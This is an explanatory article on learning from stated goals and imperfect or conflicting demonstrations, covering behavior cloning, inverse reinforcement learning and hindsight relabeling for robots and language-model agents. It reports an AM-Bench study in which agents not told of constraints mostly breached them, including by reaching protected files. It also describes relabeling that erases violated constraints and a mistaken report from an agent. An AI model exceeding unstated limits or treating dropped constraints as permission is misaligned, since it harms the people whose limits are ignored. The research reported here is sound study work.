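# Learning from a stated goal together with imperfect, failed or conflicting demonstrations

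## What a goal tells a learner, what a demonstration tells it, and how they can disagree

In imitation learning, a robot or computer program learns a task from examples. A person might steer a robot arm through the motion of putting away a cup, or type the commands that repair a server, and the learner tries to copy what the person did. Usually the learner also gets a description of the result its teacher wants, such as a sentence, a picture of the finished state or code that checks the outcome. The examples and the description often agree, but sometimes they conflict because the person slipped, took a risky shortcut or described the job badly. The learner then needs a rule for what to take from each.

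### The basic terms

For example, a person might tell a robot arm to put a cup on the upper shelf and never to carry it over the laptop on the table. Roboticists have used this kind of scene for years. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a person corrects a robot that risks a spill by carrying a cup over a laptop.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the cup, and perhaps a camera image. An *action* is what the arm does next, for example how fast each joint turns. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, and π(a | s) is the probability that policy π picks action a in state s. A *reward function* scores states or actions by how desirable they are, so a program can compare two ways of moving the cup by adding up the scores along each.

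*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot's task as a goal and constraints on reaching it. A *stated goal* is an explicit description or test of the desired outcome, such as "the cup is on the upper shelf". A *stated constraint* is an explicit limit on how the learner may get there, such as "never over the laptop". A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions that somebody offers as an example, and a *failed demonstration* is one that ends without meeting the stated goal. A demonstration that carries the cup over the laptop to the upper shelf meets the goal but breaks the constraint, so it does not count as failed and needs a different repair from one that does.

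### Copying the actions

The simplest use of demonstrations is *behavior cloning*: train a policy to predict the demonstrated action in each state. It is also the basis of most large-scale robot control today, according to Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. Training adjusts the policy to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a | s, g), summed over every state–action pair (s, a) in the demonstrations.

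Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, which is usually a neural network, and g is the goal. A policy that takes the goal as an input is called a *goal-conditioned policy*; the simplest form of behavior cloning leaves g out. A pair adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, and about 3 if the probability is 0.05. Training therefore raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did.

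The formula assumes that the demonstrated actions are the ones the teacher intended. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) derives it by starting from the policy the teacher meant to convey and measuring how far the learner's policy is from it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The only part of the divergence that depends on θ is the average of −log π_θ over the *ideal* actions. Replacing that average with a sum over a dataset of ideal actions gives the loss above. But nobody has that dataset. The robot gets a = a* + ε, the ideal action a* plus some error ε, and minimizing the same formula over those actions trains the robot to reproduce the errors.

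The loss also measures how closely the policy's actions match the demonstrated ones, which is only loosely related to whether it completes the task. A slightly misplaced grasp can put the robot in a state that no demonstration covers, so Gao and colleagues warn that low imitation error does not guarantee success. Park and Levine found that policies can also improve while the loss gets worse. On two simulated manipulation tasks, the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point and then kept rising, but their policies did much better at the end of training than at that point.

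### Inferring the aim behind the actions

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), starts from observed behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high total reward. Ramachandran and Amir point out in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that a learner with a reward function can compute a new policy when its surroundings change, for example when somebody moves the shelves. But the inverse problem has no unique answer, because several reward functions may lead to the same best policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives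 the extreme case, in which a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal.

To reason backward from behavior, a learner also needs an assumption about how good the demonstrator is. The usual one is *noisy rationality*: people choose better actions more often, but not always. Ramachandran and Amir expressed it with an exponential, and most later work follows them:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over every action a′ available in s.

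Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, meaning the total reward to expect from taking a and acting well afterward. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β times its value). β measures how reliable the person is. In *Human irrationality* (2021), β = 0 describes someone who chooses at random, and the choices approach perfection as β grows without limit. If placing a cup on the upper shelf has a value of 1 and placing it on the lower shelf a value of 0, the formula predicts that the person will choose the upper shelf 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99% of the time with β = 5. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes such a person as acting almost at random when two options are nearly as good as each other, and nearly always picking the best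 one when it is far better.

A second version of the formula applies the exponential to the total reward of a whole path, and it can give a different answer. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first step. A noisily rational traveler who chooses action by action takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. In the path version, the traveler takes each route a third of the time, which seems more sensible when the routes are equally good.

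β is hard to know in advance, and mistakes about it are not symmetrical. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is especially harmful: the learner takes a clumsy teacher for a careful one and reads slips as preferences. No single value of β will rescue the model if the errors are not random in the first place. A teacher whose arm cannot quite reach the upper shelf will miss it every time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) is an attempt to model people who are wrong in this systematic way, and it comes with a blunt warning. If noisy rationality cannot explain what people do even when the reward is known, then inverting it cannot recover the right reward from behavior alone.

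### What each signal leaves out

A stated goal specifies an outcome but not the acceptable means of reaching it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot's objective covers only one aspect of its surroundings, that objective may give no weight to the rest, including whatever stands in the robot's way.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of leaving out part of an instruction. It takes 48 tasks for language-model agents, which are programs that work through a job by calling software tools, and rewrites each one so that part of the goal, the context or the constraints is vague or missing. One task was to set access permissions on a directory without reading certain protected files. With complete instructions, agents completed 77.0% of runs and respected the constraints in 98.7%. When the constraints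 were left out, agents completed 77.5% of runs but respected the unstated limits in only 4.7%, and no run did both. When the goal was left out instead, they completed only 13.8% of runs but respected the constraints in 92.5%.

The evaluation held agents to limits that nobody had told them about, and its tasks included tools for reaching protected information or otherwise breaking the rules, so the 4.7% is not an estimate of how agents behave in everyday use. It is still the right test for the present question, because the goal was as clear as before and the agents were as capable of reaching it, yet the goal alone did not keep them away from those tools.

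Demonstrations have the opposite gap, because they give a complete example of the means but do not show which of its features matter. (A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behavior, like the distance between cup and laptop.) *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, and passes the laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. The distance may be unimportant, or it may matter a great deal and the person had too much else to attend to.

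More of the same data will not settle it. Merker and colleagues give each feature i a weight θ_i, for how much the person cares about it, and a reliability β_i, for how consistently the demonstrations reflect that. The probability of a path is proportional to exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i), where φ_i is the amount of feature i along the path, so the demonstrations can only show the product of β_i and θ_i. If that product is near zero, θ_i may be near zero (the person does not care about the feature) or β_i may be (the person was not attending to it). Both explanations fit the recordings equally well, so their robot asks the person.

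A short instruction can also clarify a demonstration. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot hands over a mug near a person and a laptop. One curved path could mean that the robot should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or move in curves. *Masked IRL* counts 242 possible preferences over five features, each of which a person might seek, avoid or ignore. The instruction "stay away from the laptop" rules out most of them. A demonstration can in turn clarify an instruction. "Stay away" doesn't specify what to avoid, but a path that curves around the laptop suggests that it is the laptop.

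### Four kinds of conflict

So far the goal and the demonstrations have only been incomplete, but they can also conflict. Suppose a person records four demonstrations for the robot with the cup, and later records four more.

| Demonstration | Route | Cup ends on | Goal met? | Constraint kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops short | Clear of the laptop | Lower shelf | No | Yes |
| Shortcut | Over the laptop | Upper shelf | Yes | No |
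| Left of the lamp | Clear of the laptop | Upper shelf | Yes | Yes |
| Right of the lamp | Clear of the laptop | Upper shelf | Yes | Yes |
| Four more, recorded later | Clear of the laptop | Lower shelf | No | Yes |

The demonstration that stops short is a **missed goal**. Only the end is wrong, so the learner can still learn from the good grasp, the steady lift and the safe path around the laptop.

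The shortcut is a **broken constraint**. The cup ends up exactly where it should, so checking the final state would miss the fault, and the route has to be checked to catch it.

The two paths around the lamp are a **disagreement among demonstrations**. Each path is fine by itself, and the problem starts when a learner tries to follow both, so a program that inspects recordings one at a time will not detect it.

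The later recordings are a **consistent departure from the goal**. Any one of them looks just like the demonstration that stops short, but four in a row are harder to attribute to chance. The goal itself may be *misspecified*, meaning that it does not match what the person really wants, perhaps because the upper shelf is loose. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give another example, in which Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have mentioned the toast to impress her friends, or she may sincerely want to eat better and keep giving in.

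Plain behavior cloning handles none of these conflicts, because its loss has no term for where the cup ends up or which route it takes. Suppose the first four demonstrations all pass through the same state when the arm turns toward one shelf or the other, and three go up and one goes down. If the policy goes up with probability p, the loss at that state is −3 log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 3/4. A policy that fits the data perfectly will therefore leave the cup on the lower shelf one time in four. One of the four demonstrations carries the cup over the laptop, so by the same calculation at the start of the route, the policy will do that one time in four.

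Giving the policy the goal as an input makes no difference here, because every demonstration has the same g, "upper shelf", and the network has no other goals to compare it with to learn what g means. What happens at the lamp depends on the form of the policy. If it outputs a single direction and is trained on squared error, it will average left and right and steer into the lamp. Once the later recordings are added, five demonstrations use the lower shelf and three use the upper. The policy then misses the stated goal in five runs out of eight, or in every run if it always takes its most probable action.

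## Relabeling a missed demonstration with the goal it did reach

The demonstration that leaves the cup on the lower shelf misses its goal of putting the cup on the upper shelf, but it is a good example of how to put a cup on the lower one. *Hindsight relabeling* replaces the goal attached to a recorded attempt with a goal the attempt did reach, and leaves the states and actions unchanged.

Relabeling is enough to correct the policy's turn toward the shelves. Of the first four demonstrations, three are now labeled "upper shelf" and one is labeled "lower shelf". All three upper-shelf demonstrations turn upward, so a policy that fits the data perfectly will turn upward every time it is given that goal, instead of three times in four. The policy can also learn what the goal input means, because it has two goals to compare.

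Relabeling makes the broken-constraint problem slightly worse. The shortcut over the laptop did reach the upper shelf, so it keeps its label and is now one of three upper-shelf examples instead of one of four. Adding the four later recordings doesn't change how a policy behaves when given the goal "upper shelf", which is right only if those recordings were mistakes.

### The procedure

Leslie Kaelbling described the idea in *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), and it became popular after Andrychowicz and colleagues published *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). Their method is for robots that learn by trial and error and earn a reward only for reaching the goal. A beginner hardly ever reaches it, so nearly every attempt earns the same reward and gives the robot nothing to learn from. Relabeling turns the failures into successes at something else:

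1. Run an attempt at goal g and store each step: the state, the action, the next state and g.
2. Pick a state that the attempt reached, and work out which goal g′ that state satisfies.
3. Copy the stored steps, with g′ in place of g.
4. Recompute the reward for each copy: 1 if the next state satisfies g′, and 0 if it does not.
5. Train on the originals and the copies together.

The swap in step 3 is valid because the goal has no effect on the physics. A cup slides out of a loose grip the same way whichever shelf the robot was aiming for. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two further assumptions: every goal has an all-or-nothing reward, and some function maps each state to the one goal it achieves. Step 5 also needs an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. This is because a robot aiming for the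 lower shelf from the start might have moved differently.

There are two common ways to pick the state in step 2. The "final" strategy uses the last state of the attempt for every step. The "future" strategy draws states separately for each step from those that came later in the attempt. For a ten-step attempt, "final" adds ten relabeled examples to the ten originals. "Future" with four relabels per step adds 40, although some will be duplicates because the last step has only one later state to draw.

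Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, compared a standard off-policy algorithm with and without hindsight experience replay on simulated robots. Relabeling raised success from 0% to 23.4% on a hand-reaching task, but only from 7.0% to 10.2% on a pushing task.

The goal can also be a written instruction, in which case a language model can write the new one.

### Deciding what counts as the same goal

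The last state of an attempt includes much more than the cup's position, such as the angle of the robot's elbow. If the whole state becomes the new goal, the robot has to learn to put the cup on the lower shelf with its elbow bent at exactly that angle.

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, relabel with a set of acceptable states instead. They add a mask q with one entry for each number in the state, set to 1 if that number matters and 0 if it does not. A state s′ then counts as reaching the reference state g if

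(1/|q|) Σ q_i (s′_i − g_i)² ≤ ε,

where |q| is the number of ones in the mask and ε is a tolerance. One reached state belongs to many such sets, so a single attempt is an example for all of them. During training, the program draws masks at random and feeds them to the policy as an extra input. Afterward, the user can choose what should count as success without retraining.

Across five learning algorithms and five simulated manipulation tasks, average success rose from 24.5% with whole-state goals to 55.0% with masks. Choosing the right variables before training gave 60.6%, but that policy can pursue only one type of goal. In a maze task whose state contains little besides the relevant position, all three versions scored between 47.2% and 47.6%. This is good evidence that irrelevant variables caused the low success with whole-state goals in the manipulation tasks. One policy trained with masks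 could switch between goals for the cube and goals for the gripper, but it still had difficulty matching the cube's position and orientation together.

### From trial and error to demonstrations

Relabeling can also help with successful demonstrations. On its way to the upper shelf, the cup passes through many intermediate positions, and the recording shows how to reach each of them. In *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019) used this to get more training data from 20 demonstrations. For each demonstrated step, they replaced the goal with a state from later in the same demonstration and treated the result as if the expert had been aiming for that state.

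The experiments used four simulated tasks: moving a point through four connected rooms, pushing a block, picking up and placing a block, and stacking two blocks. They measured the share of all feasible goals that the policy could reach. Relabeling the demonstrations improved plain behavior cloning on all four tasks. In the four-room task, a policy trained without relabeling could not reach many of the places that the demonstrations had passed through.

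The full method, goalGAIL, also lets the robot practice. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the expert's steps from the robot's, given the goal. The robot earns reward for steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's, along with the usual reward for reaching the goal. The program relabels both the robot's attempts and the demonstrations. Hindsight experience replay without demonstrations reached the same final performance, but much more slowly. With only the discriminator's reward, the robot improved quickly at first and then stalled, because its new attempts contained no information about what the task was.

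Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, recorded people without giving them a goal. People steered a simulated robot arm around a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons, doing whatever they were curious about. The program cut random windows of about a second from the recordings and labeled each one with its last state as the goal. Since there are many ways to get from one state to another, the model also learned a compact code for the way chosen in each window, so that it would not average different ways together.

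The resulting policy completed 85.5% of trials on 18 tasks that it had never seen as tasks. Eighteen separate policies, each trained by behavior cloning on 100 expert demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3%. The play policy had more data, about seven hours compared with about 90 minutes of expert demonstrations, but a policy trained on only 30 minutes of play still reached 71.8%. Lynch and colleagues found that play covered 4.2 times as much of the space of possible interactions as expert demonstrations did in the same amount of time. This wide coverage is very valuable because relabeling can only produce examples of goals that somebody reached.

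### Imitating every attempt

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) removed both the expert and the reward in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. In their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), the robot picks a goal, tries to reach it, relabels the attempt with the states it reached, and trains by behavior cloning on everything it has collected so far. It then tries again with the new policy. The loss is the behavior cloning loss with a reached state in place of the goal. Each pairing of a step with a later state is one example, so an attempt with ten actions and eleven states yields 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 examples.

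On five simulated tasks, GCSL generally did as well as or better than two established reinforcement learning methods, one of which used hindsight experience replay. It did much better at pushing an object and turning a valve, and slightly worse than the method without hindsight replay at opening a door. It also made better use of 200 demonstrations of pushing. GCSL kept improving after starting from them, while the method with hindsight replay barely improved on the cloned policy it started from. But GCSL learned much more slowly when Ghosh and colleagues fixed the way the robot collected data instead of letting it practice with its improving policy, and anyone who has only recorded demonstrations is at the same disadvantage.

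*Translating Flow to Policy via Hindsight Online Imitation* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents HinFlow, which applies the same loop to very short-term goals. These goals are *point flows*, the paths that chosen points on the gripper and the objects should follow over the next few camera frames. A planner learns to predict these paths from videos with no record of the robot's actions. The robot tries to follow them and usually misses, so a tracking program measures where the points actually went, and the policy trains on those paths as if they had been the plan.

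The robot gets no reward or signal of success, but it averaged 84% on seven simulated tasks after starting with one to five demonstrations per task and practicing for 80,000 steps. A real arm had to pick up a computer mouse and put it on a pad. With two demonstrations and 100 videos, it succeeded in 8 of 20 trials. After about an hour of practice and training, it succeeded in 19 of 20.

### When success was luck

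Relabeling gives every action in an attempt credit for where the attempt ended. That is fair if the same action in the same state always leads to the same result. If the result depends partly on chance, a bad action can still lead to the goal, and relabeling will count it as a good one.

Suppose the robot can toss the cup at the upper shelf, which works 10% of the time, or place it there with a shaky gripper, which works 50% of the time. Somebody records 1,000 attempts, of which 900 are tosses and 100 are placements. Relabeling turns a cup on the floor into an example for the goal "floor", so the examples for "upper shelf" are the 90 tosses and 50 placements that worked. A policy that imitates them will toss with probability 90/140, or 64%, and place with probability 36%. Its success rate is

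0.64 × 0.10 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.24.

That beats the 14% in the recordings, but always placing the cup would have succeeded 50% of the time. More recordings in the same proportions will not help, because the policy chooses each action in proportion to how often it was tried multiplied by its success rate. It can therefore favor a less successful action that was tried more often.

Practice can help. If the robot collects a fresh batch with its new policy, aims every attempt at the upper shelf and imitates only that batch, the odds in favor of placing grow fivefold each round, and success rises to 39% and then 47%. A robot limited to a fixed set of demonstrations can't do this. Even with practice, the problem can persist if the robot also attempts other goals. A robot that tosses cups toward a bin will occasionally land one on the shelf, and relabeling will add that toss to the upper-shelf examples.

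The theory behind GCSL has the same gap. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the learned policy's success probability falls short of the best possible by less than εT, where T is the number of steps and ε is the largest gap between the learned policy and the best fit to the relabeled data. This guarantee holds only if actions have fixed results and the data include every action. Even then, it is loose, since an ε of 0.01 over 50 steps allows a shortfall of almost one half.

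To test the case that the proof leaves out, Lei and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's actions in a pushing task. Methods that relied only on imitating their own relabeled attempts were highly sensitive to the noise. The suggested reason is that these methods treat outcomes as if the actions had fully determined them, which makes them too optimistic. For the general problem, they cite a 2022 paper by Eysenbach and colleagues, *Imitating past successes can be very suboptimal*.

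Hindsight experience replay has a milder form of the bias because it also keeps the original goals. Suppose a robot makes 100 one-step tosses at the upper shelf, and each is stored once with its original goal and four times with the goal it reached. The data for "upper shelf" then contain the 100 originals, 10 of them successful, plus 40 copies of those successes. The toss appears to work in 50 of 140 cases, or 36%, instead of 10%. By the same calculation, placing the cup appears to work 83% of the time instead of 50%. Placing still ranks above tossing, but a robot that relied on the 36% might accept a risk it should decline. *ARCHER* (2018) likens this to hindsight bias in people, who overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened. Several later methods, including *Usher* (2023) by Schramm and colleagues, try to correct the bias.

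One remedy is to also use the fact that the attempt missed its original goal, which relabeling discards. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) extends GCSL to learn from each attempt in two ways. As in ordinary GCSL, the program treats the actions as good examples for the goal they reached. It also compares the final state with the original goal and, if the two are far apart, lowers its estimate that those actions lead to the original goal.

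Straight-line distance would be a misleading measure of closeness for this comparison if a wall stood between two states, so Zhang and colleagues train a network to classify pairs of states as near or far. The near examples are pairs a few steps apart in the same attempt, and the far examples are pairs many steps apart or from different attempts.

If that judgment were perfect, the second count alone would solve the cup problem. Its loss is smallest when each action's estimate equals that action's average result, 10% for the toss and 50% for placing. The full method also trains on the relabeled successes, so some of the bias should remain. In a navigation test that sometimes replaced the robot's actions with random ones, the method still learned at low replacement rates but made only marginal progress at 7.5%.

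### A poor route to the new goal

Even when an attempt didn't reach its new goal by luck, it may be a poor example of how to reach that goal. For example, a person might lift the cup to the height of the upper shelf, get tired and set it down on the lower one. After relabeling, the robot would learn from this recording to lift the cup too high before setting it on the lower shelf.

Ding and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each demonstration is roughly the fastest way to its goal. A fastest route is also the fastest way to every point along it, so relabeling is safe. To test what happens when the assumption fails, they added noise to the expert's actions and replaced up to half of them with random ones. Behavior cloning then gave hardly any advantage over practice without demonstrations. GoalGAIL performed much better, possibly because its discriminator can reward any step in roughly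 the right direction, not just one exact action.

GCSL does not favor short routes, because its objective is only to be at the goal when time runs out. This can be an advantage when a slow route is more reliable than a fast one. It also means that GCSL could learn roundabout routes, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, though the paths in their tests were fairly direct.

### A goal that no attempt reached

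If every demonstration ends on the lower shelf, relabeling produces many examples of reaching the lower shelf but none of reaching the upper one. The policy will still accept "upper shelf" as an input, but it has to extrapolate from what it learned about other goals.

Practice can make up for a lack of demonstrations only if the robot sometimes gets near the goal by itself. When Zheng and colleagues tried HinFlow with no demonstrations, success stayed close to zero because the robot's early movements never led to anything useful. On the two tasks where they compared one demonstration with three, one was enough, and both versions performed about equally well after practice.

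Relabeling can even make the gap harder to close. Zhang and colleagues briefly trained a policy to move right whatever its goal, then let it learn to reach goals all over a flat area. Plain GCSL never recovered, because each failed attempt ended somewhere to the right and relabeling turned it into a success for a goal there, which taught the policy to keep moving right. The version that also compares each attempt with its original goal recovered and performed almost as well as a policy that had started without the bias.

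Lei and colleagues use the goals that an attempt did reach as intermediate goals. When the robot is in some state and has goal g, their program computes what a slightly older copy of the policy would do there for each of several goals visited during the attempt. It averages the results and adjusts the policy toward that average. It also trains the policy to imitate relabeled attempts and uses a learned estimate of which actions lead to g. The averaging gives the policy guidance even in states from which no attempt has reached g.

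This raised success on the pushing task to 60.5%, compared with about 10% for hindsight experience replay, and on the hand-reaching task to 75.5%, compared with 23.4%. The stepping stones contributed more than the imitation did. They rely on the assumption that all states satisfying a goal are about equally good places to continue from. A cup lying on its side on the lower shelf satisfies the goal "lower shelf" just as an upright one does, but it is harder to pick up and move to the upper shelf.

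## Relabeling the failed runs of language-model agents

When the goal is a cup's position, a short function can compute which goal a state satisfies. A language-model agent usually gets its goal as a sentence, and it observes only what its tools return, such as the contents of a drawer it has just opened. To relabel one of its runs, a second model has to determine from the transcript what the agent achieved, then write an instruction that the run satisfies. The second model can make a mistake at either step.

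Judging a finished run should still be easier than carrying one out, because the judge can read in the transcript what each action did instead of having to predict it. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method, Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL), on this assumption.

### Hindsight Supervised Learning

The agent is a language model with about one billion parameters, and the relabeler is a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. After some training on successful demonstrations, the agent goes through this loop many times:

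1. The agent attempts 18 instructions from the training set.
2. The relabeler reads each transcript and lists every goal that the agent achieved, using a description of the kinds of goal that count. The program discards runs that achieved none.
3. For each goal, the program cuts the run off at the step that achieved it.
4. The relabeler marks every remaining action as relevant or irrelevant to that goal.
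5. The program adds the results to a store of the 100 newest examples, and the agent trains on a sample of them together with the original demonstrations.

In one run, the agent had to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It put a mug on the fridge instead, and the run was relabeled as an example of "put a mug on a fridge". Successful runs are relabeled too, since an agent may achieve other goals on the way to its own.

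The loss for a relabeled run with T actions is

L = −(1/T) Σ z_t log π_θ(a_t | h_t, I′),

where I′ is the new instruction, h_t is everything the agent has seen and done before action a_t, and z_t is 1 for a relevant action and 0 for an irrelevant one. This is the behavior cloning loss with the irrelevant actions masked out. A pointless trip to the microwave stays in the history, so the agent can learn how to continue after one, but it doesn't learn to make the trip. Masking can't fix an action that is relevant but inefficient, such as paying for each item separately instead of filling a cart.

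Easy goals turn up in the store more often than hard ones, so the program samples each example with a probability proportional to

w = (n/T)^0.8 · n,

where n is the number of relevant actions. The first factor favors direct routes and the second favors longer tasks. A run with 4 relevant actions out of 4 gets a weight of 4, one with 10 out of 20 gets 5.7, and one with 4 out of 20 gets 1.1.

The reason for both steps is a bound on how far the agent can be from an ideal policy:

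Δ ≤ D + C κ √(D_H / 2) + C δ, with C = 2(T − 1).

Δ is the average difference between their action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. D and D_H are Kullback–Leibler divergences that measure how badly the agent fits the original and relabeled demonstrations, respectively. κ is the largest ratio, over all situations, of how often the ideal policy visits a situation to how often the relabeled runs do, and reweighting should lower it. δ is the average difference between the relabeled actions and the ideal ones, and masking should lower it.

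The bound is very loose. If a run can last 40 steps, C is 78, so the last term alone exceeds the largest possible Δ once δ passes 1.3%. The bound helps show what needs improving, but the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

Li and colleagues tested HSL on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) and WebShop (buying products from a simulated store). They added it to two standard training methods. One was supervised fine-tuning, which is behavior cloning on the demonstrations. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer a demonstration to one of the agent's own failures. The WebShop figures are average scores out of 100, and the others are success rates in percent.

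| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 82.1 | 78.4 | 70.0 | 63.8 |
| Fine-tuning + HSL | 93.6 | 97.8 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| DPO | 85.7 | 82.8 | 71.3 | 69.5 |
| DPO + HSL | 92.9 | 94.8 | 75.4 | 70.5 |

The gains were largest on ALFWorld, where one run can achieve several goals, and smallest on WebShop, where each run ends in a single purchase. The 70-billion-parameter model completed only 21% of the tasks in new rooms when it acted itself, but Li and colleagues checked 200 of its labels and found 180 correct. This supports the assumption that judging is easier than acting.

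HSL's results depend on masking and on how examples are sampled. With 800 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone succeeded on 55.2% of tasks in new rooms, and HSL raised this to 83.6%. Without masking, HSL reached only 58.2%, so imitating whole runs under new labels was hardly better than not relabeling. Sampling all examples equally gave 80.0%.

Another version relabeled only failed runs, and only with the last goal they achieved, as many robotics methods do. It scored 67.9%. With the full set of more than 3,200 demonstrations, it scored 70.2%, which is worse than fine-tuning without relabeling. A better agent leaves fewer failed runs to relabel, but that would explain a small gain, not a loss.

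HSL also gets few examples of goals that agents rarely reach by accident. For example, the task of examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabeled data, and the agent trained with 800 demonstrations succeeded at it only 55% of the time.

### AgentHER

HSL needs a list of valid goals and an agent that can keep practicing. The method that Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, presents needs neither. It starts from a fixed collection of failed runs, and its relabeler can write any request that a run would satisfy. Each run goes through four stages:

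1. A failure detector assigns one of six types, such as "incomplete" or "constraint violation", and a severity weight from 0 to 1. The program discards runs with nothing to recover and runs with major errors, such as invented observations, which get a weight below 0.3.
2. An outcome extractor lists what the agent found and achieved, using only facts that the transcript supports.
3. One language model, GPT-4o mini, writes a new request and rates its confidence that the run satisfies it. A second model from another developer, Qwen2.5-72B, checks the request against the transcript. The program makes up to three attempts to get a high enough rating from both.
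4. The program turns each accepted pair into training data. For fine-tuning, it pairs the run with the new request. For DPO, it presents the run under the new request as better than the same run under the original one.

If no attempt satisfies both judges, the program can still accept a request that only the first one approved, at a slightly lower threshold.

Ding used a deliberately weak agent to collect 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and a larger set of runs on ToolBench, which tests the use of online software tools. Relabeling the WebArena failures cost $2.98 and produced 2,144 accepted pairs.

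Three human annotators checked samples of the accepted pairs and rated 97.1% as valid on WebArena and 96.0% on ToolBench. With only the first judge, the figures were 94.1% and 92.3%. The samples were small, and the WebArena figures correspond to 4 bad labels out of 137 and 10 out of 169. Removing the confidence filter had a larger effect, raising the share of bad labels to 15% and lowering the trained model's success rate from 26.5% to 22.3%.

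Ding tested that seven-billion-parameter model on 200 WebArena tasks not used in training. It solved 17.8% of them after training on successes alone and 26.5% with the relabeled failures added. On ToolBench, its success rate rose from 61.2% to 72.6%. Across four models and both benchmarks, the gains ranged from 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points.

The amount of data does not explain this gain, because training on the same 3,000 failures with their original requests gave only 13.9% on WebArena, less than training on successes. However, pairing the runs with random requests gave 20.4%. Accurate labels therefore seem to account for about six of the nearly nine points gained, and something else in the process for the rest.

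### Rewriting the steps as well

HSL and AgentHER keep the agent's actions as they happened. ECHO, which Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, lets a language model rewrite the actions too. After each attempt, the model proposes goals that the agent could have reached and writes a short plan for each. The agent can consult these plans later, but ECHO does not train it. If a plan for the same goal already exists, ECHO keeps the shorter one.

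In a simulated grid of rooms, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but saw a grey star on the way, and ECHO wrote a plan for fetching the star. This extends relabeling to goals that no attempt has reached. Such a plan may not work, because nobody has carried it out. When Hu and colleagues gave 40 such plans to the agent, 34 led to the goal. Two of the failures came from impossible steps, and in the other four the agent strayed from the plan.

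ECHO earned 80% more reward than a standard agent in the grid of rooms. In a simulated workplace where the agent had to collect information from colleagues, it saved about 1.6 messages per question but was slightly less accurate than an agent that wrote general notes on its own mistakes. Ding also used ECHO's rewritten runs as training data, although Hu and colleagues did not design ECHO for this. The seven-billion-parameter model trained on that data scored 21.6% on WebArena.

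### When the broken condition disappears

A new label can be accurate and still leave out the reason the run failed. Ding gives the example of an agent that searches seven suppliers and finds one just above a price cap. If the new label omits the cap, the run is a complete and correct comparison of suppliers. AgentHER counts constraint violations as minor errors and keeps those runs, which made up 30.7% of the failures on WebArena and were among the most useful for training.

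One request was for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu and late Sunday hours. The agent found none, and the new request was for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. The judges reasoned that the missing conditions were "satisfied vacuously". That is true, but a run will satisfy any request that leaves out everything it got wrong, so checking the new request against the transcript can't reveal that conditions were dropped.

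Another published example seems to hide a plain mistake. The agent had to list a software project's open issues that nobody had updated in 30 days. It found 11 open issues, filtered them down to the 8 with recent updates and reported that none were out of date, although by those numbers three were. The new request was for all open issues with their labels and dates, and both judges accepted it.

The same thing can happen to the robot with the cup if it is told to "put the cup on the upper shelf and keep it away from the laptop" and carries the cup over the laptop. If the run is relabeled "put the cup on the upper shelf", it is a correct example of that request, and the robot learns from it that carrying the cup over the laptop is fine when nobody mentions the laptop.

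The harm from dropping the condition depends on the limit. A shopper who sets no price cap has probably accepted a higher price, but a person who doesn't mention their laptop still doesn't want coffee on it. Dropping the condition makes both limits optional unless someone states them, and the agents that Huang and colleagues tested already tended to treat unstated limits as optional.

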